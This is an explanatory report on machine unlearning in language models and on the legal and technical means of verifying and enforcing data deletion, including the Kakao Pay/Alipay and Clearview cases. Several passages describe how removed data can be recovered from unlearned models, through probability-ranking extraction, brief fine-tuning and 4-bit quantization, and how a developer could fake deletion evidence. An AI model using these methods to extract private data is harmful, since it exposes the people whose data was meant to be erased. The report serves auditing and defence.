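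Preference-based methods adapt the technique developers use to teach chatbots which answers people prefer. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the unwanted text as an answer to avoid and penalises the model by (2/β) × log(1 + (p/p₀)^β), where *p* is the probability that the model gives the text, *p₀* is that probability before unlearning, and *β* controls how quickly the penalty fades. Once *p* is far below *p₀*, the penalty is close to zero and the weights stop changing much, so NPO does less damage to the model than gradient ascent. A simpler variant trains the model to reply "I don't know" to questions about the unwanted data.

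The third approach edits internal representations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the model passes to the next. The best-known method, RMU, trains the model so that text on the unwanted subject produces near-random numbers at a chosen layer, while other text produces roughly the same numbers as before.

### Does the data come back?

By 2024 there was evidence that these methods hide information rather than remove it. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) found that 100 steps of training on ordinary web text were usually enough to restore biology knowledge that researchers had tried to remove. Most later experiments, which used newer methods and more careful tests, have had similar results.

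The study most relevant to privacy is *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hu, Tian and colleagues, 2026). The researchers invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, blood type, postcode and social insurance number, and trained a model to memorise these details. They then tried to remove some of the details with five methods, including gradient ascent and NPO. After one version of gradient ascent, the model typically answered questions about postcodes with nonsense, but the method had pushed the correct characters to the bottom of the model's ranking of possible next characters. By limiting the choice to letters and digits and picking the least likely character each time, the researchers recovered up to 97% of the postcodes. Anyone who can see the model's probabilities can do this, including anyone who downloads an open-weight model.

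Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, tested whether harmless training could bring back data that a model had unlearned. They trained a Llama 2 model with seven billion weights on TOFU's 200 invented authors, then used 50 steps of gradient ascent to remove ten of them. Further training on questions that asked for other authors' names restored the ten names within a few steps, but training on other facts about the ten authors did not. The researchers concluded that similar sentence structure matters more for relearning than similar subject matter. Paraphrasing the unwanted text in many ways before unlearning made the names much harder to bring back.

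Deliberately recovering removed knowledge takes little effort. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) reports that at most 128 examples and 16 training steps, and sometimes a single step, could reliably reverse the leading unlearning methods. The exception was TAR, for which only one of nine attacks raised the model's score on hazardous biology questions by more than ten points. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), a small Llama 3.2 model scored 0% on the removed facts after unlearning, but recovered a substantial part of them after training on only 10% or 30% of the facts, including facts not used in that training.

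Compression can undo unlearning without further training. Companies often quantize a model, or round its weights to save memory. At 4 bits, each weight can have only 16 values. If the nearest values are 0.3 and 0.4, a weight that unlearning moved from 0.32 to 0.34 still rounds to 0.3, and the change disappears. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) found this effect for most methods at 4 bits, and much less of it at 8 bits. Unlearning by plain gradient ascent persisted after 4-bit rounding, but only because it had changed the weights so much that it damaged the model.

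Quantization recovers less removed data with some newer methods. *KUDA* (2026), which edits internal representations, reports no consistent recovery at 4 or 8 bits. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports mixed results for its own method. After 4-bit rounding, the model's score for knowledge of removed news articles rose by 9.43 points to 28.80, while its score for removed books fell by 5.42 points to 25.48. Quantization also recovered little in the experiment on invented people, so a model can pass a quantization test and still reveal a postcode to somebody who reads its probabilities.

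Critics have a fair point about the tests that involve further training. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) warns that fine-tuning can add knowledge to a model that never had it. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) recommends giving the same training to a model that never saw the data, and treating recovery as evidence that information remained only if it is consistently faster than that model's learning. This objection does not affect the postcode result, because the researchers did no further training and guessing would not produce 97% accuracy on random postcodes.

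The stronger reservation is that in most of these experiments, researchers first trained the model heavily on the data. A comment that appeared once among trillions of training tokens may have left too little in the weights to recover, with or without unlearning. The results matter more for widely copied articles and people who appear in many documents.

Unlearning can also make the data it is supposed to remove easier to identify. *A General Framework to Enhance Fine-tuning-based LLM Unlearning* (2025) compared a model's internal representations of removed text with those of similar text that was not in its training data. The representations were similar before unlearning but clearly different afterwards. A model retrained without the data would not separate the two texts in this way, so the altered model fails the definition of removal. Somebody with the weights might work out whose data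 the developer had tried to erase.

### Filtering outputs

A filter blocks certain prompts or answers and leaves the weights unchanged. It is cheap and quick, and it works as long as the developer runs the model on its own servers, but anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the filter. Some methods that researchers call unlearning, such as adding instructions to the prompt or adjusting the model's probabilities as it writes, are filters in this sense. Hu and colleagues left these methods out of their tests because the original model can still be recovered.

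The CNIL accepts filters if the developer shows that they are effective and that users cannot get round them. It prefers general rules that detect personal data in answers over a list of people who have objected. The developer would have to keep such a list secure, and gaps in the answers could reveal who is on it. Bogen and colleagues note a similar problem with copyright, where a filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman must be able to recognise him, so the developer removes him from the answers but keeps him in the system.

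### Removal or suppression?

Bogen and colleagues mainly argue that "unlearning" is now used for two different goals. Removal takes away the influence of particular training data on the weights, while suppression makes unwanted content less likely to appear in the outputs. A developer that has achieved one cannot assume it has achieved the other. A filter can suppress a phone number that the weights still contain, and a model retrained without the number might still produce it by chance or by inference.

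Whether a claimant needs removal or suppression depends on what the developer did wrong. If a person never agreed to the use of her data for training, Bogen and colleagues suggest that removal is the right remedy and suppression may be irrelevant. The same goes for a newspaper whose contract forbade training. If a chatbot harms a person by repeating something painful about her, suppression helps her more. The Munich court ordered both, forbidding Suno to store the songs in the model or to distribute adaptations of them.

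Article 17 of the GDPR refers to erasing data, which ordinarily means removing it. This clearly applies to the training set. It applies to the weights only if they contain personal data about the person asking, and even then regulators allow suppression when removal would cost too much. In one CNIL example, a public figure asks for erasure from a large language model trained on public sources, and the developer may in principle refuse because retraining is so expensive. In another, a man finds that an insurance model reveals the financial settlement of his claim, and the developer must in principle offer a solution. The CNIL adds that if unlearning improves, developers may have to grant requests they can refuse today.

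EU lawmakers are moving towards writing this compromise into the GDPR, at least for sensitive data. Pinsent Masons reports that the European Commission's Digital Omnibus would accept blocking outputs if removing the data took disproportionate effort, notably if it meant "re-engineering" the model. The member states agreed their own position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) summarises their text, under which a company must delete sensitive data that it finds but may block the outputs instead if deletion is technically impossible. That sounds stricter than the Commission's version, since retraining is nearly always possible, even if it is expensive. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, so the wording may change again.

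### Fine-tuned versions, distilled copies and backups

Removing data from a model does not change the models that other companies have already built from it. A fine-tuned version starts from the old weights, so its owner has to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected model. The CNIL recommends that developers supply updated models, if necessary require customers by contract to use only the current version, and encourage anyone with an older one to delete it. A developer that has published its weights, however, has no contract with most of the people who hold them.

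A company that fine-tunes a model after approximate unlearning could also restore the data by accident. In the experiment on invented authors, the training data that brought names back contained nothing about those authors. A deployer in A might restore data this way while training a model from B to answer customers' questions, and its service would then reveal data the deployer has never handled.

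Developers may train a distilled model only on another model's answers. Those answers can contain facts from the newspaper's archive, but nobody can tell which answers would have been different without it. *Efficient Verified Machine Unlearning For Distillation* (2025) extends SISA to distilled models. The method splits both the original model and the distilled one into parts and records which parts learned from which. When the first developer retrains one part, the second has to retrain only the parts that depend on it, from the point where they first used its answers. Both developers have to cooperate from the start, so the method can't be used for the kind of distillation that Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of.

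Distillation can also help with removal. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), researchers used ordinary unlearning to suppress a model's ability in Korean or arithmetic, then trained a new model, starting from random weights, on the altered model's outputs. The new model relearned the missing skill much more slowly than the altered one did, because it had copied the altered model's behaviour but not its weights. The developer still has to pay to train a new model, and the experiment removed whole skills, not one person's details.

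Backups are easy to overlook. Developers save the weights repeatedly during training, and SISA with 20 shards and 50 slices produces up to 1,000 saved versions. Versions saved before the model first processed the newspaper's articles contain nothing learned from them, so the developer can restart training from there. Later versions contain whatever the model had learned by then, and an order that covers only the current model would let the developer restore one of them.

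## Checking that the data have been removed

Suppose the developer in B says it has removed the newspaper's articles and its readers' comments from the model. Somebody then has to decide whether to believe it. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to check such claims, identifies three parties: the data owner who asked for the removal (here the newspaper or a reader), the model provider that says it has done it (the developer), and an auditor who judges the result. The auditor could be a supervisory authority, a court's expert or the newspaper itself.

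### What the auditor can see

How much an auditor can establish depends on what the developer lets it see:

| Access | Checks it allows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Membership inference, planted marks, seeds | The developer controls every answer |
| Weights | Exact probabilities, internal representations | The developer chooses which weights to hand over |
| Training process | Replaying the logs, cryptographic proofs, attestation by hardware | The developer usually has to prepare before training |

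When the developer is abroad, the auditor can usually see only the model's answers. An authority in A can demand the weights and training logs, but it cannot send inspectors to fetch them, and the developer has commercial reasons to refuse. Like any customer, the auditor can then only enter prompts and read the answers after the service has filtered them, normally without the probabilities the model assigned to each word.

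Anyone can download and examine an open-weight model, but an auditor can check the corrected version only if the developer publishes it. Few developers publish their training logs.

### Tests on the model's answers

The simplest check is to run membership inference, a statistical test of whether a record was in the training data, before and after the removal. If the test flagged the articles before but not after, the model has changed in the right direction.

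Owners can also plant marks in advance, such as the hidden mistake described earlier. They add records that carry a small pattern and a false label, and the model should stop making the mistake once the developer has removed those records.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SMS*, compared both checks with a method of their own, model seeding. It has four steps:

1. The owner hides a personal seed, such as a faint digit, in her own pictures and leaves their labels alone.
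2. The developer trains the model to do two jobs at once, classifying the pictures and redrawing them. To redraw a picture well, the model has to learn all of it, including the seed.
3. The owner trains a small program to recognise her seed.
4. She sends a seeded picture to the service and looks for the seed in the redrawn version. After a successful removal it should be missing.

The researchers put seeds or marks in 0.6% of the training pictures, then removed several ordinary pictures with SISA, the method that retrains only one shard of the model. This table gives the share of pictures that each check reported as still in the model, before and after:

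| Pictures | Membership inference | Planted marks | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 63.86% → 57.61% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 0% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 77.43% → 68.43% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 0% |
| Celebrity faces (CelebA) | 58.37% → 53.93% | 93.27% → 92.89% | 95.38% → 3.41% |

(The paper's fuller results give 97.67% for seeds on CIFAR-10 before the removal.)

Membership inference results changed by less than ten points, although SISA had removed the pictures. The results for the marks hardly changed because nobody had asked the developer to delete the marked pictures, which are separate records from the ordinary ones. This separation causes the opposite error with approximate unlearning, because the model loses the marked records much faster than the ordinary ones. The marks can therefore disappear while the owner's real data remain. A seed avoids this problem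 because it is part of the picture that the owner wants removed.

Seeding made training about 40% slower than ordinary training on all three datasets. It also works well only if the seed is visible. With an almost invisible seed, the detection rate on CIFAR-10 before removal fell to 65.67%, so an owner has to choose between a seed that the developer might notice and one that often isn't detected in the trained model.

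The bigger obstacle is that the developer must agree to train the model this way. Wang and colleagues assume that it trains honestly and might cheat only when somebody asks for deletion. A company that scraped the newspaper's site without asking is unlikely to have built a redrawing function to help the newspaper. The experiments also used only small pictures, and a language model has no redrawn input to inspect because it predicts the next word. Xue and colleagues describe a closer equivalent for text, called WaterDrum. The owner watermarks the text with a secret key, and the signal in the model's output should vanish after removal. That depends on the watermark getting into the model, which is difficult for one newspaper among trillions of tokens.

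The survey cites research in which the same model passed one check and failed another, and warns that providers may publish only the results that suit them. An authority should therefore choose the tests itself. A provider can also pass behavioural tests without unlearning anything, as Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) showed in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*.

### Tests inside the model

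*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) treats access to the model's internals as necessary for a meaningful audit. It reports that some language models no longer produced the content they were meant to forget but still held traces of it in their internal representations. It compares audits with and without internal access to software security, where reading a program's source code gives far more assurance than attacking it from outside.

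Zhou and colleagues built a verifier on this principle. The auditor runs the original model and the supposedly unlearned one side by side, on software that exposes the representations but not the weights. It feeds both models the records that the developer should have removed, plus a matched group of records that should have stayed. For each record it measures four things:

- whether different units in the network become active
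- how far the representation has moved
- whether its nearest neighbours among other records have changed
- whether it still lies close to records of the same kind

The verifier accepts the removal if at least two of the four measures have changed clearly more for the removed records than for the matched group. Without that comparison, any update to the model might look like unlearning.

Its average accuracy was 98.9% for requests to remove a whole class, such as every picture of one person, and 94.9% for requests to remove particular pictures. Each figure is an average over six removal methods, two exact and four approximate, and three sets of images. The gap therefore reflects the type of request, not whether the unlearning was exact or approximate.

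The accuracy is impressive, but three limits make the method less useful for checking that a reader's comment has been removed. In the main experiments, a request to remove particular pictures covered 10% of the training data, and one comment is a vastly smaller share. The verifier also tends to accept incomplete removal. When the researchers removed only three quarters of the pictures in a request, it accepted the result 64.7% of the time. They tested only image classifiers, though they hope to extend the method to generative models.

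For language models, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose evidence that the developer computes itself. For each token of a text, it subtracts the logarithm of the new model's probability from the logarithm of the old model's, then averages over the text:

gap = average of (log *p*(old) − log *p*(new))

If the old model gave each token of a comment a probability of 0.5 and the new one gives 0.01, their log probabilities differ by log 50, or about 3.9, per token. The developer can show that this difference is large for the data it removed and near zero for the rest.

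Some of the eleven unlearning methods in the study did not separate the two groups well, so the researchers added a round of training that widens the gap directly. This makes the gap much less convincing as evidence that the data have been removed. An outsider who sees a large gap learns only that the developer has made certain texts improbable, which ordinary suppression also does. The outsider must also trust the developer's calculation, since only the developer has both models.

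An auditor with more access can test a developer's claim of "certified" unlearning. Such a claim states a value ε, which limits how far the unlearned model may differ from one retrained without the data. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) uses experiments to estimate a lower bound on ε. The bounds were very small for methods with a mathematical guarantee and often above 50 or 60 for methods without one. An ε of 50 allows an outcome to be about 5 × 10²¹ times as likely from one model as from the other, so it sets no meaningful limit. But the auditor has to know the training and unlearning procedures, the order of the data and the model's starting weights, all of which are in B. The audit also cannot confirm a claimed ε, only refute it. If it finds that ε is at least 0.1, the true value could still be 20.

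### Replaying the training

If the developer retrained the model without the data, an auditor can check the retraining. In the version that Xue and colleagues call proof of unlearning, the developer logs the starting weights, the data used and the rule for updating the weights at each training step. The auditor repeats some of the steps and checks that the recalculated weights match the logged ones within a small tolerance and that none of the data used in those steps is on the deletion list.

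This check needs a lot of storage. At two bytes per weight, one copy of a 70-billion-weight model takes up 140 gigabytes, so a thousand saved versions take up 140 terabytes. The auditor also needs the data and computers comparable to the developer's. Because the developer writes the log, it can forge entries that pass the check. Researchers have tried to prevent such forgery with cryptography and special hardware.

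### A zero-knowledge proof of unlearning

A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. It suits this dispute well, because the developer wants to keep its weights secret and the readers want to keep their data private. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *zkUnlearner*, apply it to retraining as follows:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the training data and to the model. A commitment is a short code that fixes the data without revealing them, so the developer cannot swap them later.
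2. A reader asks for deletion. The developer draws up a list with one bit per record, 0 for her comment and 1 for records that stay, and publishes a commitment to the list. The reader checks it and signs.
3. The developer retrains the model, multiplying each record's contribution by its bit.
4. It publishes a commitment to the new weights and a proof that it followed these rules on the committed data.
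5. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the data, the list or the weights.

In its simplest form, the third step replaces the usual average with

update = (*b*₁*g*₁ + *b*₂*g*₂ + … + *b*ₙ*g*ₙ) / (*b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*ₙ)

where *g* is the change that a record would make to the weights and *b* is its bit. With four records and the bits 1, 1, 0, 1, the result is the average of the other three, as if the third record had never existed. When a later request arrives, the developer combines the old and new lists so that a 0 can never turn back into a 1.

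The proof assumes that the developer committed to the right data at the start. It also assumes that whoever generated the system's public settings did so honestly, since anyone who kept the secret numbers behind them could fake proofs. The developer must not choose which records go into each training step, because it could pick combinations that imitate the deleted ones. *zkUnlearner* addresses this by drawing the records with a random generator whose results anyone can verify.

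Near-copies of the deleted record are harder to deal with. If another website quoted the reader's comment, the retrained model may learn almost the same thing from the quotation, and the proof would still be valid. The researchers can detect records that affect the model almost identically, but they leave open what to do about them. Deleting these records too might violate the rights of whoever owns the copy, and people could abuse a rule requiring this to remove other people's data.

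The computing requirements are small only because the models are small. The largest was a three-layer network with four inputs, four hidden units and four outputs. It has a few dozen weights, far too few for a language model. For one training step with 50 records, an ordinary desktop processor took 0.94 seconds to produce the 192-byte proof and 0.2 seconds to check it. Generating the public settings took another 8.9 seconds. Proving time grows in proportion to the number of steps, so 100,000 steps would take about 26 hours on the same processor.

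Proving training takes much more computation for larger networks. Liang, Guo and colleagues (*zkLLMPoT*, 2026) cite an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image classifier. They conclude that current techniques cannot prove the full training of a large language model.

They prove only how well a fixed model predicts a text that the auditor picks. The developer commits to the model's weights before the auditor reveals the text. The developer then returns the model's loss on the text, with a proof that the committed weights produce that number. For a model with 13 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second.

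This could let an authority in A run a reader's comment through a model in B and know that the loss came from the committed weights, even if the developer refuses to release them. But the proof does not cover how the developer trained the model, and the loss on one comment is weak evidence about whether the comment was in the training data.

### Proofs of what went into the model

A developer could also document its training as it goes. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a proof of training data as any procedure by which a trainer convinces a verifier which data produced a set of weights. The paper's own procedure relies on a model being briefly better at predicting records it has just been trained on. A verifier with saved versions of the model can therefore check whether it was trained on a batch of data at the logged time.

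That mainly confirms the data the developer declared, but someone who wants data removed needs to know that the developer used nothing else. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed, as an unsolved problem, how to prove that a dataset was not used. It added that the 2023 procedure does not work when the developer doesn't know all the data in advance, as in reinforcement learning, which developers use heavily to turn language models into assistants.

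*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) has since come much closer. Its software runs alongside the training and records a fingerprint of the data and of the weights at each step, linking the records so that any later change breaks the chain. It also repeats a random 1% of the steps to check whether the declared data produce the recorded result. For a model with two billion weights, this made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory. Liu and Sharma designed the software to make scientific results trustworthy, but a regulator could also use the certificate it produces.

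A small amount of hidden data could still get through. If the software repeats 1% of the steps and a developer has slipped undeclared data into five steps, the software would miss all five about 95% of the time. With 500 such steps, it would miss them all less than 1% of the time. The certificate is therefore better suited to checking for a whole archive than for one reader's comments. It gives full protection only if the developer publishes its training data, and it does not work for models that are already trained. Liu and Sharma also assume that the developer cannot alter or imitate the recording program, even though the program runs on the developer's own machines.

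### Attestation by hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that the owner of the machine cannot read or change. In a process called attestation, the chip then signs a statement of which program it ran, and anyone with the manufacturer's public key can check the signature. Xue and colleagues describe a system that combines SGX, Intel's version of this technology, with SISA. One part of the system tracks which shard each record influenced and updates the shard after a deletion. The other proves that the retraining, and the answers the model then gives, followed the rules.

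The auditor has to trust the chip instead of the developer. This is an improvement, but the chip is in the developer's building, and researchers extracted SGX's signing keys in 2018 with an attack called Foreshadow. Trust in the chip is also a political matter, since a European authority might accept a signature that relies on an American manufacturer's key and reject one that relies on a Chinese manufacturer's, while Chinese officials might do the opposite. Xue and colleagues consider the amount of computation that both the hardware and the cryptographic methods require a significant obstacle to practical use.

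### What a perfect proof leaves open

Even if these costs disappeared and the developer sent a flawless proof that it had retrained a model without the newspaper's data, the newspaper would not know whether its readers were using that model. Zhou and colleagues say that their method does not cover this. For an open-weight model, anyone can compare the fingerprint of the published file with the one in the proof. For a model on the developer's servers, the auditor would need a proof or a hardware signature with the model's answers. Cryptographers have built systems that prove that a committed language model produced a particular answer, and an authority could ask for such proofs at random times.

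The proof also doesn't show that other copies have been deleted. The developer may still have the old weights in a backup, in a fine-tuned version or on a customer's computer, and no calculation can rule this out. Some checks depend on keeping the old model. Zhou and colleagues' verifier compares it with the new one, and Tiwary and colleagues' full system keeps using it to draft answers, with a filter that rejects drafts resembling the deleted data. An authority that orders the old weights destroyed should therefore let the auditor finish first, with the auditor holding the only permitted copy.

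The declared dataset may also be incomplete. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) gives the example of a developer that trains first on privately scraped data and then on the approved data, but presents a proof of only the second stage. To rule this out, the auditor has to check that the declared training began from fresh random weights. A commitment also does not help if the developer left the newspaper's articles out of the list and trained on them separately. It does not show where the listed data came from, either. If the developer included answers from its old model, the new model could learn facts from the archive without training on any of its articles.

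### Why finding nothing proves little

A test that misses 95% of the records a developer used, like the membership test in the earlier example, gives almost no information when it finds nothing. If an authority thinks it equally likely that the developer removed a reader's comment or left it in, a negative result raises the probability of removal from 50% to only about 51%.

A good test would be far more informative. In the experiment on celebrity faces, the owner's program found the seed in 95.38% of cases before the removal and 3.41% afterwards. If the odds of removal were again even at the start, failing to find the seed would raise the probability of removal to about 95%. An auditor should therefore also run its test before the removal, since there is no point in repeating a test that could not detect the data then.

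Even a sensitive test covers only the model as it is on the day of the test. The experiments on unlearning showed that rounding the weights or training the model a little further can bring back information that it no longer produces. The auditor of an open-weight model should try both and compare the results with those from a model that was never trained on the data.

### What to demand of a cooperative developer

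If a developer is willing to help, an authority has several useful things to ask for. In a sensible order, these are:

1. A search of every training set for the articles and comments, including close copies, with the search method and results.
2. Fingerprints of the old and new weights, which the developer must supply before the auditor reveals its test questions.
3. Access to both models on machines that the auditor controls, or at least through software that shows their probabilities and internal representations.
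4. If the developer says it retrained, the logs and enough saved versions for the auditor to repeat randomly chosen steps, beginning with the first.
5. A list of backups, derived models and customers that hold the old weights, signed by a responsible manager.
6. Permission to check later, without notice, that the service is running the new weights.

For a large language model in 2026, these checks would give an authority good reason to believe that the developer had retrained without the data, or had at least suppressed them thoroughly, though they would not amount to mathematical proof. The checks required should also be proportionate to the case. Repeating training steps is reasonable for an entire newspaper archive but excessive for one comment, where searching the training data and testing the model's answers may have to suffice.

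An authority can ask for more with the developer's next model, because the developer can prepare. It could require a commitment to the training data before training starts, a running certificate like Liu and Sharma's, and perhaps hardware attestation for models that handle sensitive data. *TrustErase* (2026) proposes a permanent arrangement in which an independent authority certifies each deletion. It assumes an "honest-but-verifiable" provider, one that keeps the necessary secrets and serves the models as agreed.

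### What is left with an uncooperative one

If a developer does not reply, the authority can examine only its public service and any open weights it has published. The authority can record the model's answers before and after the date on which the developer claims to have removed the data. If the model still reproduces long passages of an article, that is strong evidence against the developer's claim. If it no longer does, the developer may have retrained the model, altered it or added a filter, and the authority cannot tell which.

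The authority should not take on the burden of proving that the data are still there. If the GDPR applies, the developer must be able to show that it complies, and refusing access to the data or the equipment is itself a breach. The authority can rule on that refusal without knowing what is in the weights. It can also word its order so that it can check at least part of the result from A, for instance by forbidding the service to reproduce the comments as well as requiring their removal from the model.

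## Making foreign companies pay fines and delete models

If a developer in B ignores an order from A, the authority in A can act against whatever the company has in A, or try to persuade a court or regulator in B to help. South Korea's order against Alipay and Europe's fines against Clearview are the best-documented attempts so far. Alipay had business partners that the Korean regulator could fine. Clearview says it has no office or customers in the EU, and it has paid the EU's regulators nothing.

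### The scoring model built on Kakao Pay's users

Apple sometimes bills several small purchases together, and it wanted to know how likely a customer was to be short of money when the bill arrived. It engaged Alipay, whose model gave each customer a "non-sufficient funds" (NSF) score from 0 to 100, according to Yun (2025), in *Kakao Pay and Apple fined 8.3 billion won for sharing user data*.

Alipay built the model on data about people who paid through Kakao Pay. The PIPC found that between April and July 2018 Kakao Pay sent Alipay three batches of data on about 16 million users, with 24 kinds of information including phone numbers, email addresses, account balances and the number of payments in the past seven days. From 27 June 2019 to 21 May 2024, Kakao Pay sent data about all its users every day so that Alipay could score them and update the model. Yun puts the total at 54.2 billion transmissions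 covering some 40 million people, or roughly 30 million transmissions a day. Fewer than 20% of Kakao Pay's users had registered Kakao Pay with Apple, so Apple had no use for most of the scores.

Under Korea's Personal Information Protection Act, a company normally needs its users' separate consent to give their data to another company abroad. If it only hires a foreign contractor to process the data, it has to inform the users but does not need that consent. The PIPC concluded that Alipay was working for Apple, not Kakao Pay. On that view, Kakao Pay had given its users' data to a third party without consent, and Apple had failed to tell them about its contractor.

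The PIPC fined Kakao Pay 5.968 billion won, about $4.2 million or 10 cents per person. It fined an Apple distribution company 2.405 billion won, plus 2.2 million won for failing to disclose the arrangement. It did not fine Alipay's Singapore company but ordered it to destroy the model, reasoning that a model built on an unlawful transfer was itself part of the violation. The PIPC's press release mentions no order to delete the data, which Alipay could use to train the model again.

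### The Seoul ruling

Kakao Pay sued to have its own sanctions annulled. It argued that it had lawfully outsourced the scoring to Alipay and had sent the data in hashed form (as codes calculated from the original details). On 11 June 2026 the Seoul Administrative Court dismissed all its claims.

The court agreed with the PIPC that Alipay was Apple's contractor, according to Asia Business Daily's *Fintech Industry on Alert After Kakao Pay's Defeat*. Apple used Alipay's scores to decide whether to approve payments and whether to bill purchases singly or together. 박 (2026) reports in *카카오페이 판결 후폭풍…금융권 위수탁 관행 흔들린다* that the judges treated the 24 kinds of data and the resulting score as substantially the same information, and found that the scoring benefited Apple. Bizhankook reports that Korea's financial supervisor had read all nine contracts between Kakao Pay and Alipay and found that none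 entrusted Alipay with the scoring.

Kakao Pay's users had agreed to the use of their data for identification, authentication and billing. *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay* (Sung, 2026) reports that the court held this consent did not cover the transfer or the scoring. The court also noted that Kakao Pay had sent data about people who did not use Apple's services.

Korean financial companies fear that, under the ruling, ordinary outsourcing to AI and cloud firms will count as disclosure to third parties. It would if the courts extended the reasoning to every contractor that uses its own algorithms. But a bank that hires an AI firm to detect fraud against the bank itself is in a different position, because the bank gives the instructions and gets the benefit.

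Kakao Pay appealed on 24 June, so the ruling is not final. If a higher court decides that the transfer was lawful outsourcing, the PIPC's reason for ordering the model's destruction would no longer hold. The court did not review that order in its June ruling, because Alipay was not a party, and no other court is known to have reviewed it.

### Did Alipay destroy the model?

There is no public evidence that it did. In December 2025 the PIPC announced the results of a check on 108 orders and recommendations. Asia Business Daily's *Naver, Kakao, Meta and Others Complete Improvements* (2025) reports that companies had carried out 103 of them or submitted plans to do so, and describes changes made by Meta, Amazon Web Services and a travel agency. MLex's *South Korea flags 95% follow-through on privacy corrective orders* (2025) reports that the check covered deadlines between October 2024 and June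 2025, and that five cases, including orders about the eye-scanning project Worldcoin, were still under review. Neither article mentions Alipay.

Alipay's order may be among the 103, and Alipay may have obeyed it. But the PIPC counts a submitted plan as a success, and it has not published a certificate of destruction or said how it would check one. Ignoring the order would have cost Alipay little in direct penalties, because the maximum fine for doing so was 30 million won, or about $21,000, when the order was issued.

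Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer writing for the IAPP, a professional association, sees the case as proof that regulators can and will go after a company's most valuable asset. *South Korea redefines privacy accountability with Alipay as test case* (Lee and Swift, 2025) calls it a rare cross-border move. The case shows that a regulator is willing to order a foreign company to destroy a model, but it is still unknown whether the company will obey.

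### What the PIPC could do through Kakao Pay and Apple

The PIPC relied on companies doing business in Korea for almost everything it achieved. It investigated Kakao Pay and questioned Apple, which said Kakao Pay or Alipay was responsible for the scores, according to Asia Business Daily's *Apple Pay's Arrogance Crosses the Line*. The PIPC fined only Kakao Pay and Apple.

Kakao Pay also controlled the supply of data. Alipay calculated the scores from a daily feed, so once the feed stopped in May 2024, it could not produce up-to-date scores for Kakao Pay's users even if it kept the model. Kakao Pay was the only Korean payment service on Apple's platform that used Alipay's scoring system, so the model had already been out of use in Korea for eight months when the PIPC ordered its destruction. A language model keeps working without new data from its source, so the newspaper could not disable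 one by blocking the developer's crawler.

The Korean side has also faced later sanctions. 박 (2026), in *경찰, '고객정보 유출 혐의' 카카오페이 본사 압수수색*, reports that the financial supervisor fined Kakao Pay another 12.976 billion won in February 2026, and that police searched its head office on 6 and 7 July. The suspects named so far are the company and members of its staff.

Alipay had commercial reasons to cooperate. Kakao Pay was an early partner in its international payment network, as Asia Business Daily's *Alleged Illegal Transfer of Personal Information on Alie* notes, and an affiliated Alipay company owned about a third of Kakao Pay's shares. Those shares were a large asset in Korea, but the PIPC would have had trouble using them to enforce its order because they belonged to a different company from the one that received it.

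If Alipay had scraped the data from public websites, there would have been no Korean partner to fine and no feed to cut off.

### Model deletion in the United States

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, was ordering companies to destroy models before the PIPC did. Three of its cases are the usual precedents:

- **Everalbum (2021).** The company ran a photo-storage app and used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. The FTC accused it of misleading them about this, and of keeping pictures after people had closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with those pictures.
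- **WW (2022).** The company, formerly Weight Watchers, ran a diet app that collected data from children under 13 without proper parental consent. It paid $1.5 million and agreed to destroy any models or algorithms built on the data.
- **Rite Aid (2023).** The pharmacy chain used face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters, and the system wrongly flagged customers. The FTC barred it from using the technology for security for five years. Rite Aid had to delete the images and any models derived from them, and tell third parties that had received the images to do the same.

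All three orders came from settlements, so no judge had to decide whether the FTC could impose the remedy on a company that resisted. The companies were also American, so an American court could make them pay the penalty for breaking a final FTC order, which can exceed $50,000 per violation.

In 2024 the FTC extended the idea to a foreign company. It accused the antivirus maker Avast, which had Czech roots and was based in Britain, of selling its users' browsing histories through a subsidiary. Avast agreed to pay $16.5 million and to delete the data, along with any products or algorithms the subsidiary had derived from it. Avast had good reason to settle because it belonged to an American company by then.

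The FTC has since become less willing to restrict AI companies. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told the FTC to review orders that might burden AI innovation. That December the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, a writing tool that it had accused of helping customers produce fake reviews. That order had not required Rytr to destroy a model, and the decision did not cover the orders against Everalbum, WW and Rite Aid. But a European authority that wants the FTC's help with an American developer is now asking an agency that has been relaxing its own rules on AI.

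### Clearview's unpaid fines

Clearview has no European partner comparable to Kakao Pay. The Dutch figures come from Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO*, and the dates and amounts for all other countries come from Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe*.

| Country | Date | Fine | What Clearview had to do | Payment reported |
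|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million | Delete the data and stop collecting | None |
| UK | May 2022 | £7,552,800 | Delete UK residents' data and stop | None; appeal pending |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | Delete the data and stop collecting | None |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million | Comply within two months | None |
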